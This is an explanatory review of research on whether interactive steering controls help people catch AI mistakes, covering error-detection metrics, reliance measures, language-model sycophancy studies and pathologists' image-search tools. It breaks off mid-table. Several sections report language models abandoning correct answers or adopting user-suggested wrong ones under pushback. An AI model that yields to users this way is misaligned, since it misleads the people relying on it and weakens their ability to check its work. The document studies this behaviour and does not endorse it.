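# Do interactive steering controls help people catch AI mistakes?

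## What are steering controls, and how is catching a mistake measured?

Steering controls are the features of an AI tool that let a person change what the tool produces next. A chatbot user uses one when asking for a shorter draft, and a programmer uses one when stopping a coding agent partway through a job. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by browsing, clicking or running code. Designers add these controls partly for convenience and partly for safety, because AI systems still make errors, often fluent and plausible ones, and a person who can redirect the output can presumably also correct them.

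Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and points out that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the means to act. A steering control supplies the means. Researchers have studied whether it also helps people see that something is wrong, working with doctors, search users, programmers and people supervising agents. The answer also matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks that the human supervisor could not fully check alone.

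### Steering, inspecting and reading an explanation

Suppose a woman is using an AI assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. She refines the output when she asks for a less tiring itinerary. She filters when she ticks a box to see only direct flights. She re-queries when she asks again, in the same words, in new ones, or with a follow-up such as "is the castle really open on Monday?" She edits the plan when the assistant lists the steps it is about to take and she deletes "book the hotel". She takes over when she stops the assistant while it is filling in the booking form and types the dates herself.

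All of these change the output that follows. An inspection control leaves the output as it is and lets the user explore or test it. She might open the web page that the assistant cites for the castle's hours, or step through its reasoning line by line, which may change her opinion of the itinerary. A static explanation is a sentence of reasons or a few highlighted words that arrives with the answer and requires no action from her.

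Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) drew a similar distinction in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, a review of research on human-AI interaction. They found that work on explainable AI mostly leaves users passively receiving explanations. They counted an interaction as active only if it was explicit, intentional and informed, meaning that the user starts it, knows it will affect the system and understands roughly how. By that standard, a shopping site that guesses a visitor's tastes from clicks does not offer steering, even though the clicks change what appears next.

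Some features are hard to classify. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built interfaces that let people change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction would change. Although the user is acting, this is inspection because the prediction for the real case stays the same. A follow-up question could count as a re-query, because it produces new text, or as inspection, because the user may ask it only to probe the first answer.

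In *Position*, a paper on coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define steerability by comparing what an agent does after a user intervenes with what the user wanted the intervention to achieve. They define verifiability as how closely the user's judgement of the output matches the truth about it. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. An agent could follow every instruction while its user judged the results no better than chance. If a user redirects an agent because of a mistaken belief and the agent complies, the steerability score can be high even though the resulting program is broken.

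### Four outcomes that studies often blur

A user study of a steering control might show that the final output improved, that users recognised wrong outputs as wrong, that they trusted the tool more, or that they felt more confident in their own judgments. Only recognising wrong outputs counts as catching a mistake, and the other results can occur without it.

Comparing only finished plans doesn't show whether a user spotted an error or removed it by luck. Suppose the castle is closed on Monday, when the Lisbon itinerary schedules the visit. The user doesn't know this, but she finds Monday crowded and asks for something gentler, so the assistant moves the castle to Sunday. Using a control improved her plan, but she didn't catch the mistake, and it would have remained if she had liked a busy Monday. Steering can also introduce errors. If the itinerary names the right station for the train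 home, she might misremember and "correct" it, and the assistant might make the change. Researchers therefore need to record the user's verdict on the first output before any steering, and another verdict at the end.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with AI. The test makes a related distinction between submitting wrong work and not knowing what the submitted work contains. After candidates hand in their work, they lose access to the AI and have to describe what they submitted. They get credit for an accurate description even if the work is wrong.

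Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured several of the outcomes. Eighty people checked an AI's solutions to four school-style maths problems, two solved correctly and two not. For 37 of them, the solutions were split into self-contained steps with clickable links between them, designed so that a user could correct a faulty step and have the AI redo the rest. The other 43 saw solutions produced by ordinary step-by-step prompting. People rated the new design more useful (5.83 against 5.43 on a seven-point scale) and easier to use, but their trust did not differ and they did not judge the solutions more accurately. They classified 62% correctly, against 68% in the comparison group, a difference well within chance on a task where guessing gives 50%. Only 13 of the 37, and 24 of the 43, correctly recognised a mistake in any first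 answer, so the rest had no occasion to repair one. The sample was small and the participants were online workers with little at stake, so the study cannot rule out a modest effect on judgement in either direction.

Liu and colleagues had found much the same with their what-if interfaces. People considered them more useful in some tasks but did not reliably make better decisions with them. In an exploratory analysis of the reoffending prediction task, users of the interactive version were more likely to fixate on a defendant's age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

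Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from how people act on an AI's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice anyway, having decided it is the best option available. Trust and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust-scale scores correlated with following the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people accept.

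Confidence in one's own verdict is also different from trust in the AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked about confidence after every decision ("How confident do you feel in your decision?") but about trust in the AI only once, at the end. A person can be very confident in their verdict that the AI is wrong. Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI don't necessarily change together, even on the same question. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people were more confident in themselves than in the model throughout, and that the size of the gap depended on how the interface displayed the model's uncertainty.

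*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should have. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight asked participants to rate their confidence. It concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether reliance was appropriate, and that accuracy alone does not show how a person reached the right answer.

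### Catch rate, false alarm rate and d′

The simplest measure of detection is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a user rejects. To calculate it, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong, so many plant errors themselves (seeded errors), which can be tricky. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused in all five trials and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. They instead used code to insert the errors after the model had replied.

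A user who rejects every output catches every error, so we need to measure the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a user rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people distinguish signals from noise, uses both rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

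The theory supposes that every output gives its reader some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the usual model draws them as two bell curves of equal width. The user picks a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, counted in standard deviations:

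d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% roughly −1. A d′ of 0 means the user rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. The position of the threshold is the response criterion, the user's general readiness to reject:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means a person is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means they are quick to reject. Moving the threshold changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change d′.

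In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. One group of users checks them with interface A, and another with interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 75 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.35 |
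| Criterion c | 0.51 | 0 |

Interface B's users caught more errors, so B would look better on catch rate alone, but they also rejected 20 correct outputs. Their verdicts were right 75% of the time, against 84% with A. Accepting every output unread would have scored 80%, because 80 of the 100 outputs were correct. For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53. For B, the values are 0.67 and −0.67, which gives 1.35. B's users were therefore more suspicious and slightly worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If A's users became suspicious enough to catch 15 errors as well, then under the model they would reject about 16 correct outputs, compared with the 20 that B's users rejected.

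B can still be useful. It prevents three more misses than A but adds twelve more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed error does over four times as much harm as a needless rejection. In medicine it may do far more than that. The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. The rarer they are, the stronger the impression that something is wrong should be before a user acts on it. A level of suspicion that works well in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong would be exhausting with a tool that errs once in a hundred times. Because accuracy and the total harm from mistakes both depend on the setting, d′ is the fairer measure for comparing how two interfaces affect people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

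Estimating d′ precisely takes a lot of data. With 20 wrong and 80 right outputs, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.34, so if these results came from a real study, we could not tell which interface was better. Small sets can also produce catch rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues adopt, is to add half a case to the number rejected and a whole case to the total, so that four errors caught out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. They also advise placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that checkers who reject whatever looks odd will wrongly reject some true statements and score lower.

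Many studies report a coarser score for "appropriate reliance", which combines how often users followed right outputs with how often they overrode wrong ones. This score can rise even when people catch no more mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

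### When the user answers first

Overreliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong. If users must accept or reject each output, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate. But a user may accept a wrong answer because the AI's advice led them to abandon a right one, or because they would have made the same mistake unaided, and counting acceptances doesn't distinguish the two. To separate these cases, Schemmer and colleagues had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They kept only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right, and defined two fractions.

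Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept a right first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on each. In the experiment, 199 people sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Half the participants also saw static explanations, which highlighted words in the reviews. With explanations, people were more likely to accept help they needed (RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance), but they were no better at resisting wrong advice (RSR stayed at about 70%).

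The two fractions also show how final accuracy can mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) contains a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser, and its two behavioural terms are RSR and RAIR under other names. If h is the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's, and their errors are independent, then

final accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·RSR + (1 − h)·a·RAIR

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. With an RSR of 0.7 and a RAIR of 0.4, the pair is right 78.7% of the time. If a new feature makes the person more deferential, so that RAIR doubles to 0.8 and RSR falls to 0.5, accuracy rises to 88.1%. But when the person is right and the AI is wrong, the person now switches to the wrong answer 50% of the time instead of 30%. The higher accuracy is a success for many purposes, but measuring only the final decisions would miss that the person has become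 a weaker check on the AI.

RSR leaves out cases in which the user and the AI both start out wrong. Suppose a user sees 20 wrong outputs. Her own first answer was right for 10 of them, and she kept 7 of those answers. On the other 10, she had made the same mistake as the AI, so she saw no reason to object. Her RSR is 70% (7 of 10), but her catch rate is 35% (7 of 20). RSR also can't be calculated when nobody can produce a first answer, as when an agent delivers a long report or a thousand lines of code.

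All these measures are harder to apply when the user can steer the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) notes that the measures grew out of experiments in which an AI offers one label and a person accepts or rejects it. In a conversation, the user refines prompts and keeps some paragraphs but discards others, so by the end it may be hard to say whose answer it is. The cleanest studies of steering avoid this problem by requiring the user to judge, at a set point, whether a particular output is right.

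### Confidence when wrong

At that same moment, researchers can ask users how sure they are. The informative measure is confidence when wrong, which is how sure users are when they accept a wrong output or reject a right one. We learn little from average confidence across all cases, because people who judge better have good reason to feel surer.

In the interface A example, users gave 84 correct verdicts and 16 mistaken ones. If they reported 80% confidence in the correct verdicts and 60% in the mistaken ones, a colleague with time to recheck a few cases would know to start with the less confident ones. If a new control then raised confidence in the mistaken verdicts to 80% without changing any verdict, the catch rate, false alarm rate and d′ would stay the same, and average confidence would rise only slightly, from about 77% to 80%. But the mistaken verdicts would no longer stand out, so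 users would lose a reason to recheck them.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of how people check the record of an agent's steps, a redesigned display increased users' confidence, "especially when users were wrong." Confidence doesn't always match competence in other work with AI either. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared ways for students to work with a chatbot. Students learned the most with one design but judged their own understanding most accurately with another.

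### Better discrimination or more confidence?

The evidence has to distinguish between two hypotheses about steering controls. One is that controls improve discrimination. Asking again gives the user a second answer to compare with the first, and editing a plan makes her read it, so either might expose an error she would have skimmed past. If so, users should reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones, which would raise d′. Their confidence should also fall, or at least not grow, when they are wrong. The rival hypothesis is that controls mainly raise confidence. A user who has shaped an answer may feel that she has checked it, when she has only made it more to her liking. In that case, d′ should stay about the same while her confidence rises as much in her mistaken verdicts as in her correct ones.

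## What does it show when an AI keeps or changes its answer after you steer it?

People often use a steering control as a test. The woman planning her weekend in Lisbon asks "is the castle really open on Monday?", gets the same answer again and takes this as a sign that it is right. If the assistant had switched to "closed on Mondays", she would have distrusted its first answer. If steering helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, this is one likely way, because the AI's reaction could give her information that the first output lacked. How much she learns depends on how often the AI keeps right answers, and how often it keeps wrong ones, when steered in the same way.

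### What an unchanged answer is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this:

posterior odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(answer stays | right) ÷ P(answer stays | wrong)

The odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so an 80% chance of being right means odds of 4. P(answer stays | right) and P(answer stays | wrong) are the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that stay the same after steering.

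Suppose the assistant gets 80% of such questions right and keeps 95% of its right answers when someone asks again. If it also keeps 40% of its wrong answers, an unchanged answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. The odds rise from 4:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%. If it keeps 85% of its wrong answers, the multiplier is only about 1.1 and the probability rises to about 82%.

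When an answer changes, the formula uses the shares of right and wrong answers that change. If 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones change, the odds that the first answer was right fall to 0.33, a probability of 25%. If only 15% of wrong answers change, the probability falls only to 57%, so the first answer is still more likely right than wrong even though the assistant dropped it.

| Of 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong | 40% of wrong answers survive | 85% of wrong answers survive |
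|---|---|---|
| Right answers that stay | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers that stay | 8 | 17 |
| Right answers that change | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers that change | 12 | 3 |
| Chance the first answer was right, if it stays | 90% | 82% |
| Chance the first answer was right, if it changes | 25% | 57% |

If a user rejected every answer that changed and accepted the rest, her false alarm rate would be 5% in both columns. Her catch rate would be 60% in one column (d′ = 1.90) and 15% in the other (d′ = 0.61).

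Asking again doesn't expose errors that the assistant makes consistently. If it learned the castle's hours from an outdated page, it will probably give the same wrong hours each time. If wrong answers survive re-asking 95% of the time, as right ones do, an unchanged answer leaves the probability that it is right at 80%. Asking five times helps little, because an error that has survived one re-query is likely to survive the next. The test is equally useless with an assistant that changes its answer whenever anyone questions it. Users rarely know how often right or wrong answers survive, so someone who gets the same answer twice can easily feel 95% sure when the evidence supports only 82%.

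### Telling a bird classifier where to look

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), 18 machine-learning experts, mostly master's and PhD students, could steer a bird classifier and see whether its answer changed. The classifier identifies a bird's species by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of its training photographs. In the static version, users saw the predicted species and five training photographs with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which squares of a 7 × 7 grid the classifier should use, and see the updated prediction and explanation. In one example, the classifier labeled a cardinal a summer tanager when it used only patches from the body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak.

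Users had to accept or reject the classifier's original prediction, whatever it did next, so the study is an unusually direct measure of error detection. The classifier had misidentified half of the 600 birds, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 1,400 decisions, users judged 73.6% of predictions correctly with control and 72.7% without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.75). The catch rate was 59.4% with control and 60.1% without.

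Users rejected 13.2% of right predictions with control and 14.8% without. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.35 with control and 1.30 without. Pooling treats all the decisions as if one person had made them. Even on that assumption, the gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Users with control tried new patches about twice per bird, and how well they judged depended on what happened when they did.

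| Original prediction | After the user chose new patches | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.4% |

When a prediction persisted after steering, users apparently took that as a sign it was correct. This helped them when the prediction was right, but when a wrong prediction persisted, their verdicts were little better than chance. The photographs may explain some of this gap, because a wrong prediction is more likely to persist if the bird closely resembles the predicted species, and users would struggle to reject such a prediction with any interface.

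The test was somewhat informative. These averages imply that roughly 74% of right predictions and between 28% and 47% of wrong ones stayed the same after steering. An unchanged prediction should therefore have raised a user's estimate of the chance that it was right from 50% to between 61% and 72%. Perhaps users gave this evidence too much weight, or they learned little from it that they couldn't already see in the photographs.

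Nguyen and colleagues propose two explanations for the lack of benefit. The birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier usually focused on the right part of the image without help. The classifier also begins by shortlisting 50 similar training photographs, and if the true species isn't among them, users can't get the right answer by choosing different patches. For one photograph of a chipping sparrow, a user's changes led the classifier to predict four other kinds of sparrow, but never the right one. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that users became more confident in a prediction when it didn't change, but they report no confidence ratings to confirm this.

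### Changing the facts of a case

The what-if interfaces that Liu and colleagues built are inspection controls, but they can lead users to a similar inference. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In both, they could alter details such as age or prior arrests and see whether the AI's prediction changed. In the third task, they used a short biography to identify which of five professions someone had, and they could delete words to see what difference each one made.

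Each task had 1,296 online participants, split between six groups that got no AI help, static highlights or interactive features, in various combinations of training and test. The interactive features brought no reliable gain in accuracy and didn't reduce overreliance. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive features in both training and test accepted the most wrong predictions, though not significantly more than the group with static explanations. People found the interactive help more useful in the two tasks about defendants. Interactive users also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7.

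Liu and colleagues found the fixation on age and race by asking people which features had influenced them most. Interactive users named age more often in the pretrial task and race more often in the reoffending task. Race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so prejudice may not be the whole explanation. But in the pretrial task, interactive users were less likely to name prior convictions, which predicted the outcome better than age did. When they disagreed with the AI, interactive users had a higher error rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

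The design of the AI helps explain why users learned so little from the experiments. Liu and colleagues used linear models, which give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. Changing a defendant's age from 22 to 40 moves the score by the same amount for every 22-year-old, so whether the prediction flips depends only on how near the score was to the cut-off. A flip therefore shows that the prediction had low confidence. It can't reflect facts missing from the model's data, such as whether the defendant has found a job. One participant in a pilot study said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

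### Challenging a language model

The bird classifier changed its prediction because its input changed. A language model may also change its answer because the user seems to want a different one, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When it switches after the user asks "are you sure?", it may have detected a mistake, or it may only be matching what the user seems to want.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test called the FlipFlop experiment. A script asked ten language models questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged each answer with one of five phrases. Some phrases were neutral, and others claimed authority, such as a PhD in linguistics. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

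Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so whether an answer changed was slightly informative. After a plain "Are you sure?", the models kept 75.2% of right answers and 63.6% of wrong ones. If the original answer had an 80% chance of being right, seeing the model keep it would raise that chance to 83%, and seeing the model change it would lower it to 73%. A user who discarded every answer that changed would therefore throw away more right answers than wrong ones.

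Those models are now old, and many newer ones keep their answers more often under pushback. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models within the same families and found up to 81.4% less sycophancy in larger models and up to 21.6% less in models optimised for reasoning. Models still differ widely. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed 0.8% of the answers that one open model had demonstrably learned and 38.6% of those that another had.

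Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that whether a model changes its answer depends even more on the subject than on which model it is. They graded 103,939 replies from eight models, two of which they also ran with maximum reasoning. The models conceded well-anchored facts only 1.3% of the time, but they endorsed the user's personal choices in 77% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted a wrong answer more often when it took more clues to refute. This is a problem for anyone who tests an answer by challenging it, because models yield most readily on claims that are hard to check, and users often can't easily check those claims either.

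### Giving in or reconsidering

How often a model changes its answer doesn't alone show whether it is giving in or correcting itself. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply and then gave a final answer. When replies were limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), one of the models, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on a set of general-knowledge questions and dropped 8.4% of its right ones. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and dropped 13.6%.

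Whether this raises accuracy depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·c − a·k

Challenging the model raises its accuracy only when its initial accuracy, a, is below c ÷ (c + k), because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. A user who always challenged the model and always took the second answer would get the same gain without using any judgement or catching any mistakes.

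The tone of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the AI changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened about 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 conversations with eleven commercial models and compared each challenge with a control in which nobody challenged the answer. The control matters because some answers change when the model simply answers again. In one part of the study, six of the models tracked two counters through rounds of arithmetic, so every answer was either right or wrong. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers far more often than its right ones by redoing the sums. The share of its replies with written calculations rose from 15% without a challenge to at least 70% under most of the polite challenges. Between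 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer.

By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, when the user fairly confidently asserted the opposite answer. It mostly changed its answers without showing any calculation. If a model behaves like this, an answer it keeps after a challenge is less likely to be right than it was before.

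Huang and Zhang also inserted their own worked derivations into the conversation as Sonnet's earlier answer. When the user disputed a correct derivation, Sonnet abandoned it in 4% to 6% of replies. When one round of the derivation contained an error, Sonnet corrected the answer in 38% to 57% of replies. The table below applies Bayes' rule to these and the earlier measurements, using the same 80% prior each time so that the results can be compared.

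| Measurement | Right answers that stay | Wrong answers that stay | Chance right, if unchanged | Chance right, if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, "Are you sure?", ten models | 75% | 64% | 83% | 73% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4, all five challenges | 90% | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, short replies | 92% | at most 88% | at least 81% | at most 73% |
| Lee, Qwen3-4B, long replies | 86% | at most 57% | at least 86% | at most 56% |
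| Huang and Zhang, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked derivations | 94–96% | 43–62% | 86–90% | 30% |

Lee's figures are bounds because the correction rate leaves out cases in which the model replaced one wrong answer with another. The best result here reduces the user's doubt from 20% to 10%, and it comes from a task in which the model can recalculate the answer. Sonnet's changed answers were more informative than its unchanged ones, since a change lowered the probability that the original answer was right to 30%.

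Making a model more resistant to pressure does not necessarily make it more informative when the model keeps an answer. Lee adjusted the internal activations of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers. It no longer dropped any right answers, but its corrections also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Because the model now kept nearly all its answers, keeping one was almost no evidence that it was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off and distinguishes giving in to a bare objection from updating on evidence. Users need selectivity, meaning that the model changes wrong answers and keeps right ones. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants and found that willingness to update does not by itself imply selectivity.

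### What the user puts into the question

Whether a model changes its answer can depend on how the user words the challenge. Huang and Zhang compared challenges that asserted the opposite answer with challenges that only disputed the one given. On moral questions, the models that changed their answers most often under one kind of challenge were not especially likely to do so under the other. GPT-5 mini, for example, changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that helpful changes were most common after simple rebuttals, while harmful changes were most common after rebuttals with citations.

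A model may repeat an answer that the user suggests. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what users do in a follow-up (ask again, agree or object) from any answer they mention. On short factual questions, models changed many wrong answers when the user stated the right one, and many right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. So if the woman in Lisbon asks "isn't it closed on Mondays?" and the assistant agrees, she may think two sources support her belief when the only source is her own suggestion.

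Asking the question again in neutral terms avoids this problem but may have no effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with or without advice from a fictitious second model. Overall, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the earlier answer was visible and there was no advice, it never changed. A model that never changes its answer keeps the wrong ones as well as the right ones, so the user can't learn from an unchanged answer whether it is correct. Opposing advice had too strong an effect, lowering the models' confidence more than Bayes' rule would justify.

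### Errors that survive every re-query

Starting a new chat clears the earlier answer, but it doesn't fix an error that the model makes every time. Tran took 81 trivia questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one re-query. Further re-queries in the same conversation fixed two of the errors, and a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, but that is little help to users who don't already know the answer.

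Lee's finding that a small model can correct 43% of its errors is compatible with this result, because the tests differed. Lee's questions listed four options, including the right answer, and the models had room to reason. Tran's models had to answer briefly from memory, and Tran deliberately selected errors that had already survived once. Reconsidering is more likely to help when the model can work out the answer than when it has learned something false.

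A variation in which Tran gave the model the option to abstain was more revealing. The model abstained on 94% of the questions where it had kept a wrong answer and 62% of those where it had kept a right one. On these figures, an answer the model still gave would have about a 96% chance of being right, up from 80%. That estimate rests on only about five wrong answers that the model still gave, and users would have to accept a tool that declined to answer most questions it could get right.

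As models get larger, a greater share of their errors may be ones they repeat consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer repeated it. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. For one model's answers to science questions, an automatic check that looks for disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person who repeats a question by hand also relies on disagreement between answers, but has far fewer answers to compare.

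Different models do not usually share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Asking a different model could therefore be a much stronger test than asking the same one again, if the second model also tends to confirm right answers. For example, if the second model agreed with 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its agreement would raise the probability that the first model's answer was right from 80% to 97%. Its disagreement would lower that probability from 80% to 47%, and the user would still have to find out which model was mistaken.

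## Do refinement tools help doctors notice AI errors?

A doctor can often judge an AI's output directly, whereas the traveller asking about the castle doesn't know its opening hours and has to rely mostly on the assistant's reaction. Steering controls might work better for doctors, who know what many mistakes look like and may only need a way to follow up a suspicion. Researchers have given doctors several kinds of control, from sliders on an image search to open conversation with a language model, but they have mostly measured usefulness, trust and the quality of final decisions. Few of the trials below provide anything like a catch rate, and none isolates the effect of a steering control on it.

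### Searching for similar tissue

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases by examining tissue under a microscope. When they are unsure about a case, they often look for similar images from earlier patients. Cai, Reif and colleagues built an image search for this purpose, called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), and describe it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). A pathologist gives SMILY an image of a patient's tissue, and it returns about 15 similar images per page, along with the diagnosis each earlier patient received. It doesn't propose a diagnosis. Its typical error is to return a medically irrelevant image, for instance because that image and the patient's both contain a large benign gland.

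To find similar images, SMILY passes each image through a neural network that turns it into 128 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers work like coordinates on a map where images that look alike lie close together. SMILY then returns the images closest to the patient's. But tissue can be alike in many ways, and a pathologist may care about inflammation in one search and the shape of the glands in the next. SMILY has three main tools that let the pathologist specify which similarity matters.

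With refine-by-region, the pathologist crops the image to a region such as a single gland. SMILY computes a new point for the crop and searches for neighbours among crops of similar size, so the surrounding tissue no longer affects the results.

With refine-by-example, the pathologist pins search results that show the right feature. SMILY averages the points of the pinned images and searches around that average, ignoring the original image. If the map had only two dimensions and the pinned images lay at (4, 1) and (6, 3), SMILY would search around (5, 2).

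With refine-by-concept, the pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands. To build the sliders, Cai and colleagues had two pathologists mark which of 100 images contained each feature. A simple classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the points of images with the feature from the points of images without it. The concept direction runs at right angles to this boundary, towards the images that have the feature. If q is the point for the patient's image, v the concept direction and s the slider setting, the new search starts from

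q′ = q + s·v

In two dimensions, with q = (2, 3), v = (1, 0.4) and s = 0.5, the search would move to (2.5, 3.2). The neural network stays the same.

In a blind comparison, pathologists saw more of the requested feature after refinement in 99% of cases with the sliders, 88% with cropping and 82% with pinned examples, so the controls did steer the search. But at its highest setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue, whose small dots resemble heavily fused glands.

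### More trust in the tool, but no more certainty about the patient

Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images to which other pathologists had given conflicting diagnoses. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional search, which gave a plain ranked list, for the other three.

| Average rating on a 7-point scale | SMILY | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
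| Effort required | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust in the tool's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust in the tool's "benevolence" | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

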